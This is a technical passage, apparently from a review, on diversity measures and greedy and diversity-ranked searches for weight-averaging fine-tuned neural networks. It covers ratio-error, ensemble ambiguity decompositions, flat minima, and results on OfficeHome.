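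Bolton and colleagues also use a cosine, but between the complete weight vectors, including the pretrained weights. Including the pretrained weights can hide the difference between the updates. If the pretrained vector has length 100 and two updates of length 1 are perpendicular to it and to each other, the cosine between the complete vectors is 0.9999, although the cosine between the updates is 0.

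### Equal ratio-error, unequal usefulness

Ratio-error doesn't separate errors the candidate could help correct from errors it might introduce. Suppose the current average makes 200 errors on 1,000 validation images, and there are two candidates, B and C.

| | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 200 | 300 |
| Errors shared with the average | 120 | 150 |
| Average wrong, candidate right | 80 | 50 |
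| Average right, candidate wrong | 80 | 150 |
| Ratio-error | 160/120 = 1.33 | 200/150 = 1.33 |
| Share of images where exactly one is right | 16% | 20% |
| Share of images where both are wrong | 12% | 15% |

The two have the same ratio-error, but B is right on 80 of the average's errors and C on only 50. C makes up the difference with mistakes of its own. If $E_S$ and $E_i$ are the numbers of errors made by the average and the candidate, then

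$$d_D = \frac{E_S + E_i}{N_{\text{shared}}} - 2,$$

so the number of the average's errors that the candidate gets right is

$$E_S - N_{\text{shared}} = E_S - \frac{E_S + E_i}{d_D + 2}.$$

At a fixed ratio-error of 1.33, for every 100 extra errors the candidate makes, it is right on 30 fewer of the images that the average gets wrong. A candidate with 466 errors, including all 200 of the average's, would have the same ratio-error but would be right on none of those images.

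Other measures of difference don't solve the problem. The rate at which exactly one model is right is higher for C because it counts C's extra mistakes as diversity. Correcting for errors shared by chance doesn't help much either. If the models' errors were independent, the average would share 40 errors with B and 60 with C. It actually shares three times as many with B and two and a half times as many with C, so C again looks more different. A search that ranked candidates by disagreement would try C first and, if C passed the validation test, would add it without trying B at that step.

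Adding B to the average may not fix the 80 images that B gets right and the average gets wrong. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis therefore sorted images by whether the current average and the new ingredient got them right. For images that only the ingredient got right, they recorded how often the new average also got them right. This measures the ingredient's benefit more directly, but it requires building and testing the new average, which is work that ranking by diversity is meant to reduce.

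This difficulty predates weight averaging. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten statistics that use only whether each classifier is right or wrong. They ran four experiments on how these statistics relate to the ensemble's accuracy and to one another. They acknowledged proven links between diversity and accuracy in some special cases, but concluded that their results "raise some doubts about the usefulness of diversity measures" for building ensembles in practice.

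Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten diversity measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. They used two benchmark datasets and ensembles of three classifiers, each given a different part of the input features. Only two measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of majority voting: a measure of how difficult the examples are, and double-fault, the share of examples that both classifiers in a pair get wrong. This did not surprise Shipp and Kuncheva, because both measures depend indirectly on accuracy. In the worked example, double-fault favours B, with 12% against 15% for C, partly because B makes fewer errors in total. These older results concern small prediction ensembles, so they are only indirect evidence about averaged networks, but in both cases weak models can be mistaken for different ones.

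One response is to include accuracy explicitly in the measure. In a thesis on ensembles, Ko proposed "compound diversity functions", which combine diversity with the performance of each classifier, and reported a strong correlation with ensemble accuracy. That correlation doesn't show that diversity contributes much, because the members' accuracy alone would predict some of the ensemble's accuracy. A fair test would compare how well the compound measure and individual accuracy alone predict ensemble accuracy.

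Bolton and colleagues trained a predictor on 240 merges of pairs of language models, without assuming in advance whether more difference is better. The predictor estimates how well a merged model will score on a task under each of three merging methods. Its inputs include KL divergence, the cosines between activations and between weights, Euclidean distance and the size of each model's weights. Computing these measures takes only a small set of unlabelled inputs, but training the predictor required the scores of all 240 merges. The models each had about 7 billion weights and were fine-tuned for different tasks, such as coding and mathematics, so what the predictor learned may not hold for many copies fine-tuned on one task.

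### Distance from the ingredients or from their average

All these measures compare two models, but an average may have ten ingredients. Ramé and colleagues describe a set of $M$ models by its average pairwise diversity, the mean over all pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(\theta_i, \theta_j).$$

Rojas and Alvarez-Melis object that this mean can hide redundancy. For example, a set might contain two pairs of identical models, with a distance of 3 between the pairs. Four of the six distances between models are then 3 and two are 0, so the mean is 2. Four models that are all 2 apart have the same mean, although the first set contains only two distinct models. To keep the information that the mean loses, they also use multidimensional scaling, which draws the models as points on a flat map that preserves the distances between them as well as possible.

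The selection step uses $d(\theta_S, \theta_i)$, the difference between the current average and each remaining candidate. Ensemble theory gives a reason for this choice. In Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), the benefit of combining models comes from an "ambiguity" term, the mean squared gap between each member's prediction and the ensemble's prediction. Like $d(\theta_S, \theta_i)$, this term compares each model with the combined prediction, whereas average pairwise diversity compares members with one another.

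Ratio-error corresponds only loosely to ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on how far apart the outputs are and needs no labels, while ratio-error counts mistakes and so does need them. The reference point is also an averaged model rather than an ensemble of predictions.

Comparing candidates with the individual ingredients rather than with their average can change which one looks useful by ratio-error. For example, three ingredients might all fail on the same 100 difficult images, and each might also fail on 100 others that the other two get right. Suppose their average fails only on the 100 difficult images. A candidate that fails on those 100 and on 50 that all three ingredients get right has a ratio-error of 150/100, or 1.5, with each ingredient. With the average, its ratio-error is 50/100, or 0.5, and it gets none of the average's errors right. The candidate looks more diverse when compared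 with the ingredients because ratio-error then counts mistakes that averaging has already removed.

The choice makes no difference to a ranking by squared Euclidean distance. For $n$ ingredients with average $\theta_S$,

$$\lVert\theta_i - \theta_S\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}\lVert\theta_j - \theta_S\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate furthest from the average also has the largest mean squared distance from the ingredients.

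Distances from the average also tend to shrink during a search, because the average moves towards the middle of the pool. If the models scatter independently around a common centre, each at an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from it, then a new candidate's expected squared distance from the average of $n$ models is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. This falls from $2\sigma^2$ with one model in the average to $1.25\sigma^2$ with four. Raw distances from early and late in the search are therefore hard to compare. For their main analysis, Rojas and Alvarez-Melis recorded where each chosen model ranked among the candidates still available.

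### Diversity on validation data and on shifted data

The two main studies of averaged models measured diversity on different data. Ramé and colleagues computed ratio-error and CKA on the held-out domain to explain how well an averaged model performed there. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis ranked candidates using data from the training domains, following DomainBed's rules. A link between diversity and accuracy, both measured on the held-out domain, would help Rojas and Alvarez-Melis's search only if models that differ on the training domains also differ on the held-out domain.

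Differences between models measured on validation data may not predict their differences on shifted data. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data can behave differently under shift, which Ramé and colleagues call underspecification. For example, one model might recognise chairs by their outline and another by the texture of the wood. Photographs contain both cues, so the models may make nearly the same errors on them. A line drawing has the outline but no wood texture, so the models would differ sharply on it. A search that compared them only on validation photographs would rank the pair as similar.

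Ratio-error also depends on how hard the images are. If two models have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ and their errors fall independently, the expected numbers of unshared and shared errors have the ratio

$$\frac{e_A + e_B - 2e_Ae_B}{e_Ae_B} = \frac{1}{e_A} + \frac{1}{e_B} - 2.$$

Ratio-error is the number of images that only one model gets wrong divided by the number that both get wrong. If the models' errors are independent and each is wrong on 20% of images, the ratio-error is 8. If harder images raise both error rates to 40% and the errors remain independent, it falls to 3. A lower ratio-error on shifted data may therefore mean only that both models have become less accurate.

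Ratio-error is also less reliable when models are accurate, because they share few errors. If two models each make 50 errors on 1,000 validation images and 30 of those errors are shared, the other 20 from each model give a ratio-error of 40/30, or 1.33. With 25 shared errors it would be 2.0, and with 35 it would be 0.86. A different sample of images could easily change the shared count by five, so small differences in ratio-error are a poor basis for ranking accurate candidates.

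Measures that need no labels partly solve this problem. Disagreement, KL divergence and CKA can be computed on unlabelled images from the new source, which are the data the model will face. They show how much two models differ on those images, but not which model is right. Weight distances can't be adapted to the new data because they don't depend on the images.

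## Why should models that make different errors average well?

If one model's estimate is too high and another's is too low, averaging the two cancels part of the error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked this out exactly for ensembles that average the numerical predictions of several networks. Later researchers extended the result to classifiers and, as an approximation, to averaged weights.

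### The ambiguity decomposition

Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the predictions of $M$ networks for one input, $\bar f$ their mean and $y$ the correct answer. Each network's error has two parts, its gap from the mean prediction and the mean prediction's own error:

$$f_m - y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Square both sides and average over the networks. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

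$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions around the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity. It can't be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never higher than its members' average.

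Greater spread doesn't always help, as two predictions of a quantity whose correct value is 10 show:

| Predictions | Mean member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 and 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 and 18 | 34 | 25 | 9 |

Moving the first prediction from 8 to 6 raises the spread by 7 and the mean member error by 6, so the ensemble improves. Moving the second from 14 to 18 raises the spread by 16 but the mean member error by 24, so the ensemble gets worse. It also becomes worse than its better member, whose squared error is 4.

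Krogh and Vedelsby faced this trade-off when they trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave. To increase the spread, they withheld a different part of the 200 training examples from each network. They expected the extra spread to outweigh the resulting loss of accuracy in each network. On average over 12 runs, the ensemble did equally well whether each network trained on 160 examples or on all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples could make the ensemble better or worse.

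Less accurate members can be the better choice. In *Learning with ensembles* (1995), Sollich and Krogh exactly solved a simple model of an ensemble of linear networks. They found that large ensembles benefit from members that overfit, or fit chance patterns in their own training data.

The decomposition also shows when a new candidate helps. Suppose an ensemble of $n$ networks has squared error $E_S$, the candidate has squared error $E_i$, and $D$ is the mean squared gap between their predictions. With equal weights for all $n+1$ networks, the new error is

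$$E_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+1}E_S + \frac{1}{n+1}E_i - \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}D,$$

which is an improvement if

$$E_i - E_S < \frac{n}{n+1}D.$$

If four networks have an ensemble error of 0.165 and $D$ is 0.05, a candidate helps as long as its error is below 0.205. A candidate that differs more can be less accurate and still help, which is the basic argument for trying dissimilar candidates first. But $D$, like ratio-error, can also be large because a candidate is inaccurate, so the search still has to check each candidate's effect on error.

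### Classification and accuracy

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, generalised the decomposition to other loss functions. For a loss $\ell$, members' predictions $q_m$ and a combined prediction $\bar q$,

$$\ell(y, \bar q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(y, q_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(\bar q, q_m).$$

This holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, but squared error requires combining predictions with an ordinary mean, while cross-entropy requires a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities. Taking that geometric mean is the same as averaging the networks' raw scores before converting them to probabilities. An ordinary average of the probabilities also has a cross-entropy no higher than the members' mean cross-entropy, but how much lower it is depends on the correct label.

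Wood and colleagues then average over repeated training. Bias is the error of a model's typical prediction across many training runs, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that prediction. Apart from noise in the labels, the result is

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Diversity here is the expected value of the ambiguity term. Increasing it reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed, so Wood and colleagues argue against maximising it. In one of their experiments, which used ensembles of small networks to classify handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100. The larger networks still made the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were lower.

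In experiments with decision trees, adding more trees of the same depth to an ensemble left bias and variance constant, and all the improvement came from diversity. Selecting models from an existing pool is harder, because each choice can change the members' average quality as well as their diversity.

Accuracy doesn't follow this formula. Suppose three classifiers vote on an example and split two to one. If the majority is right, the members' mean error is 1/3 and the ensemble's error is 0. If the majority is wrong, the mean error is 2/3 and the ensemble's error is 1. The disagreement is the same, but voting helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that, for accuracy, the gain from combining classifiers always depends on the labels, whatever the method of combination, so measures that don't use labels, such as the disagreement rate, can't determine it.

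### From predictions to weights

An averaged model runs only one network, so the decomposition doesn't apply to it directly. Ramé and colleagues connect the two cases by approximating each ingredient's prediction with a straight line around the average weights $\theta_S$:

$$f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\theta_S) + \nabla f(x,\theta_S)^{\top}(\theta_m - \theta_S) + O(\lVert\theta_m-\theta_S\rVert^2).$$

Averaging over the ingredients removes the middle term, again because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The averaged model and the prediction ensemble therefore differ only by a term of second order in the distance between the weights.

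The toy network with weights 1 and 4 in opposite orders shows what second order means. Each weight is 1.5 away from its average. The averaged model returns 6.25 and the ensemble returns 4, so the gap is 2.25, which is $1.5^2$. If the weights were 2.4 and 2.6, each would be 0.1 from the average and the gap would be 0.01. Making the distance 15 times smaller makes the gap 225 times smaller.

Ramé and colleagues combine this approximation with a 1996 result by Ueda and Nakano on prediction ensembles. Let $\mu(x)$ be the mean prediction over all the fine-tuning runs that could have taken place, with different hyperparameters, data and random seeds. The bias is $y - \mu(x)$, the variance is the expected squared gap between one run's prediction and $\mu(x)$, and the covariance measures how far two runs deviate from $\mu(x)$ in the same direction. The variance of a mean of $M$ predictions is

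$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left[M\,\text{var} + M(M-1)\,\text{cov}\right],$$

so the expected error of the averaged model is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The last term, called locality, depends on $\bar\Delta^2$, the expected squared distance between the average and the ingredient furthest from it. The table omits this term and uses a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.08.

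| Number of models | Error with covariance 0.06 | Error with covariance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.161 | 0.123 |
| No limit | 0.160 | 0.120 |

Averaging four models with low covariance can work better than averaging any number with high covariance. Averaging $M$ models improves on a single model by $\frac{M-1}{M}(\text{var} - \text{cov})$, which is the expected ambiguity of the set. If all runs make the same predictions, covariance equals variance and averaging gains nothing.

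Varying the hyperparameters more widely lowers the covariance but usually moves the weights further apart, which makes the locality term larger. Ramé and colleagues' formula doesn't give the size or sign of that term for a particular set of models. In practice they require only the weaker condition of linear mode connectivity. A prediction ensemble can use models whose weights are too far apart to average.

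### Covariate shift and concept shift

Ramé and colleagues use the formula to explain why averaging helps under covariate shift. They model the network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. For a fixed test set, the mean variance of its predictions is approximately

$$\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{2\lambda}\,\text{MMD}^2 + C.$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the training inputs are from the test inputs. $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ is the similarity of a training input to itself, and $C$ doesn't depend on the distance between the two sets. Fitting the training data constrains predictions less on inputs far from that data, so predictions from different runs can vary more there.

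But averaging helps more only if variance rises by more than covariance, because the gain depends on the difference between them. Suppose a shift doubles the variance in the example from 0.08 to 0.16. If covariance rises from 0.06 to 0.08, the gain from averaging four models grows from 0.015 to 0.060. If covariance also rises to 0.16, because the shift leads every model to the same mistake, the gain is zero. The proof covers only variance, so only experiments can show whether models' errors stay different enough under a particular shift.

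Concept shift mainly increases bias. Where training and test inputs overlap, Ramé and colleagues show that the squared bias is close to the mean squared difference between the old and new labelling rules, provided the models fit the training domains well on average. The models have all learned the old rule, so averaging them can't recover the new one. If concept shift raises the squared bias in the example from 0.10 to 0.30 and changes nothing else, a single model's error rises from 0.18 to 0.38. Averaging four models with covariance 0.06 still removes only 0.015 of that error.

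Covariate shift can also increase bias. If the test set contains inputs that could never have appeared in training, the models may all extend what they learned in the same wrong way. Ramé and colleagues treat this as a separate part of the bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. They suggest addressing it with pretraining that gives images from the old and new domains similar features.

### Applying the theory to a search

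The formula for averaged weights assumes squared error, but the searches measure accuracy. It also describes the expected result over random runs, while a search picks specific models from one pool. The Gaussian-process assumption, or kernel regime, is needed only to link covariate shift to variance. It is reasonable for very wide networks, but the proof also assumes that training inputs are not very similar to one another. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a looser version of this assumption better fits what is observed in trained networks.

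The formula also requires identically distributed runs, so that every ingredient has the same bias and variance before training starts. Drawing each run's hyperparameters independently from the same ranges meets this requirement, but taking snapshots from a single run doesn't, because later snapshots have trained for longer. Ramé and colleagues solve this problem by numbering the snapshots in random order, which doesn't change their average.

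The same device would work for the models that a search selects, but the formula would then describe the search's typical choices instead of the original pool. A search for dissimilar models might lower covariance but raise bias or variance, and the formula doesn't show which effect is larger. The ambiguity decomposition avoids this problem for prediction ensembles because it holds for any fixed set of models. But using it to predict error on shifted data requires the members' errors on that data, and a search that follows DomainBed's rules can't measure them because it has no labels for that data.

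### The acceptance test in weight space

There is an exact version of the decomposition for averaged weights if the loss has the shape of a smooth bowl. Near a minimum $\theta^*$, a common approximation is

$$L(\theta) = L^* + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss and the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The algebra is the same as for squared error, so for $n$ ingredients

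$$L(\theta_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}L(\theta_j) - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j \in S}(\theta_j-\theta_S)^{\top}H(\theta_j-\theta_S).$$

A candidate with equal weight then passes a test that rejects any increase in loss exactly when

$$L(\theta_i) - L(\theta_S) \leq \frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_S)^{\top}H(\theta_i-\theta_S).$$

The right-hand side is the extra loss the candidate is allowed for its distance from the average, with distance weighted by curvature. A candidate that is far away along a completely flat direction is allowed no extra loss and must be at least as good as the current average. Euclidean distance ignores curvature, so it can rank candidates in the wrong order.

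The approximation assumes that both models lie in the same bowl-shaped region of the loss, where the midpoint between them can't have a higher loss than the average of their two losses. If the midpoint's loss is higher, there is a barrier between the models and the approximation no longer applies.

The test's guarantee doesn't carry over to shifted data, because the loss there may have its minimum at different weights. For example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ might have validation loss $\theta^2$ and loss $(\theta-1)^2$ on shifted data. If the current weight is 0.5 and the candidate's is −0.5, their average is 0. The validation loss falls from 0.25 to 0, so the search accepts the candidate, but the shifted loss rises from 0.25 to 1.

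*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of this test to language models trained to forget specified content while keeping their other abilities. It sorts the candidates by a score that combines forgetting and retention, and weights each model in the average in proportion to its score. A candidate stays in the average unless adding it lowers the combined model's score.

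If the candidate's share is $w$, the factor $n/(n+1)$ in the condition becomes $1-w$. The search tries candidates in descending order of score, so $w$ is at most $1/(n+1)$. For the same current average, the condition is therefore at least as easy to meet as with equal weights. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that ordinary greedy search often kept one or two fewer models than their method and usually improved the score by less.

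Their experiments also show why the test's choice of loss matters. During unlearning, the training loss kept changing in one direction while the test score first improved and then got worse. Even so, models from different runs lay in a shared basin of good test scores, and the best point was often between them. Judging each average by its measured score lets the search find such a point even when the training loss is a poor guide.

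### Flat minima

Another explanation for the success of weight averaging is that it finds flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Cha and colleagues gave this explanation for SWAD, their method of averaging many snapshots from one training run. As Ramé and colleagues summarise the theory, it limits the error on the test domain by a sum of the form

$$\frac{1}{2}\text{Div}(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \gamma}\hat{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta + \delta) + \text{complexity}.$$

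The first term measures how much the input distributions differ. The second is the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights, which is low when the minimum is deep and flat. The third depends on the size of the training set and the complexity of the network.

Ramé and colleagues object that flatness and shift appear in separate terms of the upper bound on error. A flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent, so the theory doesn't explain why averaging should help particularly under covariate shift. This is a fair criticism of the bound as an explanation, but the bound doesn't rule out other benefits of flatness.

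Their experiments with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) are more direct evidence. SAM trains a network to have low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights. On OfficeHome, with art as the hidden domain, SAM found minima at least comparable in flatness to those from averaging snapshots of one run, but its accuracy was lower. Combining SAM with snapshot averaging made the minima flatter still without improving accuracy. Ramé and colleagues also averaged models from separate runs, with these accuracies in percent on the art images:

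| Model | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Greedy search, up to 20 models | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Uniform average of 20 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Uniform average of 60 | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM slightly improved the single model but made every average worse. Ramé and colleagues found that snapshots from a SAM run had lower ratio-error than those from an ordinary run, which suggests that SAM reduced the diversity of the models being averaged. The differences are small and come from one hidden domain, but SWAD shows the same pattern across five DomainBed datasets. Replacing ordinary training with SAM raised mean accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% without SWAD, but lowered it from 66.9% to 65.5% with SWAD. Flatness may help individual models, but it doesn't seem to explain the further gain from averaging.

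The flatness theory gives a different reason for choosing distant ingredients. If they lie on opposite sides of a wide, flat basin, their average may land near the middle, where the surrounding loss is low. Differences between their predictions don't matter in themselves, because two averages with equal training loss and flatness have the same error limit, even if one combines near-copies and the other combines models with very different errors.

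### Closeness to the centre

Jang, Yun and Han, in *Model Stock* (2024), relate an averaged model's accuracy to its position within the cloud of fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and used the average of all 50 models to estimate the cloud's centre. The models were almost exactly the same distance from this centre, with a standard deviation below 0.1% of the mean distance. The directions from the centre to different models were close to perpendicular.

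| Model | Distance from centre | ImageNet accuracy | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| Average of 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| Average of 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| Average of 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| Average of 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Accuracy rises on both ordinary and shifted data as the average approaches the centre. Jang and colleagues also created models by adding random noise to the central weights, without further training. On ImageNet, these did about as well as fine-tuned or averaged models at the same distance from the centre, which suggests that where the weights lie matters more than how they were produced.

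However, the table fits the variance explanation equally well. If models differ only by chance, the squared distance of their average from the centre falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of models. The part of the error that averaging can remove also falls as $1/N$. Both explanations therefore predict that the second model provides about half the total gain. In the experiment, it provided 60% of the gain on ImageNet and 56% on the shifted sets.

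The two explanations differ more clearly over models whose weights are far from the current average. Candidates that differ only by random seed are all almost equally far from that average, so ranking them by weight distance provides almost no information. Their predictions may still differ in useful ways, which would matter under the variance explanation.

In a pool with mixed hyperparameters, some candidates may lie much further out. Suppose the average contains $n$ models at distance $r$ from the centre, all in perpendicular directions, and a candidate lies at distance $R$ in another perpendicular direction. Adding it brings the average closer to the centre only if

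$$R^2 < \left(2 + \frac{1}{n}\right)r^2.$$

With one ingredient in the average, the candidate can be up to 1.73 times as far from the centre as that ingredient. With four ingredients, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A search by Euclidean distance would try the outermost candidates first, and these are the most likely to exceed the limit. Jang and colleagues established this geometry only for runs with the same hyperparameters, so a pool with mixed hyperparameters may not have a single centre of this kind.

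Their own method compensates for large differences between models by moving towards the pretrained weights. For each layer, it measures the angle $\varphi$ between two fine-tuning updates and gives the average of the two fine-tuned models the share

$$t = \frac{2\cos\varphi}{1+\cos\varphi},$$

with the rest going to the pretrained model. At an angle of 30 degrees, the fine-tuned average gets 93% of the weight. At 60 degrees it gets 67%, and at 90 degrees it gets none. Under the centre explanation, a wide angle means that the average of two models is still far from the centre, so the method relies on it less.

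## Does diversity-ranked search beat greedy search on the same models?

Diversity-ranked search may do better than greedy search on shifted data, but the evidence comes from one experiment and is inconclusive. At a 2024 ICML workshop, Rojas and Alvarez-Melis presented two new methods, diversity-ranked search and a slower "greedier" search that they used as a benchmark. They ran both alongside greedy search on the same pools of fine-tuned networks. On images from an unfamiliar domain, diversity-ranked search came closer to the benchmark than greedy search did. But they did not test diversity-ranked search directly against greedy search, and the two methods differ in more than the order in which they try candidates.

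### The new searches step by step

All three methods start with the model that has the highest validation accuracy, and none of them ever removes an ingredient. Greedy search then tries each remaining model once. Greedier search considers every remaining model at every step:

1. Average the current ingredients with each remaining candidate in turn, and measure the validation accuracy of every resulting average.
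2. Find the candidate that gives the highest accuracy. Add it if the new average is at least as accurate as the current one.
3. Repeat with the candidates that are left, and stop when every possible addition would lower accuracy.

Diversity-ranked search settles for the first acceptable candidate:

1. Measure how much each remaining candidate differs from the current average, and sort the candidates from most to least different.
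2. Average the first candidate on the list with the current ingredients, and measure validation accuracy.
3. If accuracy does not fall, add the candidate. Otherwise set it aside and try the next one.
4. After an addition, return the rejected candidates to the pool and start again from step 1. Stop when no candidate on the list passes.

The ranking sets only the order in which the search tries models, and whether it adds a model still depends on validation accuracy. The search rejects a very unusual model that lowers accuracy. If only one candidate passes, the search adds it even if it is the least unusual. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis's pseudocode adds another model to the average before measuring the differences, which looks like a slip because their text describes differences from the current average.

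The searches differ widely in cost. With 40 models, greedy search tests 39 averages after the initial sorting. Greedier search tests 39 in its first round, 38 in its second and so on, which gives at most

$$39 + 38 + \dots + 1 = 780.$$

In the experiment, it typically stops within ten steps, well before that. A run that ended with ten ingredients would take 345 tests, over nine successful rounds and one unsuccessful round.

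Diversity-ranked search needs at least 39 tests, even if every model it adds is the first on its list, because the last round still has to try all the remaining models. It needs as many as 780 if the only acceptable candidate is always last. It therefore never needs fewer tests than greedy search. Ranking by ratio-error adds almost no computation, because the initial sorting already produced each candidate's predictions and the latest acceptance test produced the predictions of the current average. Ranking by Euclidean distance requires comparing the weights but no further passes over the images.

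### Three searches on one invented pool

Suppose a pool contains four models, A, B, C and D, in descending order of validation accuracy. D differs most from A, and B differs more than C from the average of A and D. The averages have these validation accuracies, in percent:

| Ingredients | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 82.0 |
| A, B | 82.1 |
| A, C | 82.6 |
| A, D | 82.3 |
| A, B, C | 82.4 |
| A, B, D | 82.5 |
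| A, C, D | 83.0 |
| B, C, D | 83.2 |
| A, B, C, D | 82.2 |

The searches take different routes from the same start:

| | Greedy | Diversity-ranked | Greedier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A (82.0) | A (82.0) | A (82.0) |
| First addition | B (82.1) | D (82.3) | C (82.6) |
| Second addition | C (82.4) | B (82.5) | D (83.0) |
| Last candidate | D fails (82.2) | C fails (82.2) | B fails (82.2) |
| Final average | A, B, C (82.4) | A, B, D (82.5) | A, C, D (83.0) |
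| Averages tested | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Diversity-ranked search gains 0.1 points over greedy search by trying D first. It misses the better pair, A and C, because D passes the test and is accepted before C is tried. At the next step it accepts B, again without trying C. Greedier search tests both B and C at that step and finds a better average, but uses twice as many tests overall.

None of the three searches reaches the best average, which combines B, C and D, because they all start with A and can't drop it. Greedier search would need a way to swap one ingredient for another, which would take it from A, C and D to B, C and D in one move.

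Greedier search is optimal only one step at a time, although Rojas and Alvarez-Melis call it "optimal" and treat it as a "gold standard". It can finish behind searches that use less compute. If A, C and D scored 82.5 instead of 83.0, and A, B and D scored 82.7 instead of 82.5, greedier search would stop at A and C with 82.6, while diversity-ranked search would still reach A, B and D and finish 0.1 points ahead. Whether greedier search is a good benchmark therefore depends on how it performs on real pools.

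### The OfficeHome experiment

Rojas and Alvarez-Melis largely followed the set-up of Ramé and colleagues on OfficeHome, starting the final classification layer from random values and varying the hyperparameters between runs. They used ten pools of 40 ResNet-50 models for each of the four held-out domains, 1,600 models in total, and ran each search on all 40 pools.

One version of diversity-ranked search ranked candidates by ratio-error, and the other by squared Euclidean distance between weights. Neither used the held-out domain to choose which models to average.

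For every number of ingredients, they subtracted the accuracy of greedier search from the accuracy of each other search, averaged the differences over the 40 pools and calculated a 95% confidence interval. When a search stopped early, they carried its final accuracy forward. The final results were:

| Search | Validation data | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Significantly below greedier | Significantly below greedier |
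| Ranked by ratio-error | Significantly below greedier | Below greedier, but the interval just includes zero |
| Ranked by Euclidean distance | Significantly below greedier | Below greedier, but the interval just includes zero |

Part of greedier search's lead on validation data comes from how it selects models. With two ingredients, it can't be behind on that data, because it has tested every pair that contains the best model. It also picks the highest of many noisy scores, which favours candidates that happened to suit the validation images. If 39 candidates were equally good and each measured gain had an independent standard error of 0.3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.6 points better than it was.

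The held-out domain gives a fairer test, because greedier search never used its images. Greedier search beat greedy search there, so a more thorough search on familiar images produced a better average on unfamiliar ones. This result was not guaranteed, since in the CLIP experiments of 2022 the averages that did best on ImageNet tended to do worse on shifted data.

Greedier search's lead over the other searches grew until about the fourth addition and then shrank. The ranked searches fell less far behind than greedy search and recovered sooner. Much of the recovery came after greedier search had stopped in many pools, when its score there was no longer changing. Greedier search therefore needs fewer ingredients to reach a given accuracy, but this makes little practical difference because an averaged model takes the same compute to run whether it has five ingredients or thirty. Final accuracy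 matters more, and on shifted data the ranked searches came close to greedier search.

The results do not establish that diversity-ranked search beats greedy search. One search can be significantly below a benchmark while another is not, even if the two hardly differ. For example, greedy search might trail the benchmark by 0.50 points with a margin of error of 0.45, and ranked search by 0.40 points with a margin of 0.42. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the searches differ by only 0.10 points. A direct test would subtract greedy search's accuracy from ranked search's accuracy in each of the 40 pools and calculate a confidence interval for the mean difference. Because both searches ran on the same pools, this would remove the variation between pools that affects them equally.

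The published curves average over all four domains, which could hide a benefit on clip art and a loss on photographs. Ten repetitions per domain make that average more precise, but a prediction for a fifth domain would still rest on only four examples. The results appear only as graphs of differences, without a table of accuracies.

### Which models the searches chose

To investigate why greedier search did well, Rojas and Alvarez-Melis ranked the remaining candidates at each step by how much they differed from the current average, and recorded where the chosen model ranked. A random choice would fall in the middle of this ranking on average. Measured by ratio-error, the first four models that greedier search added were more diverse than random choices, while the first seven that greedy search added were less diverse.

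Greedy search's apparent preference for similar models probably comes partly from ratio-error, which also counts a candidate's own mistakes as diversity. Greedy search tries accurate models first, so it will tend to pick models with low ratio-error even when they are just as useful as higher-scoring ones.

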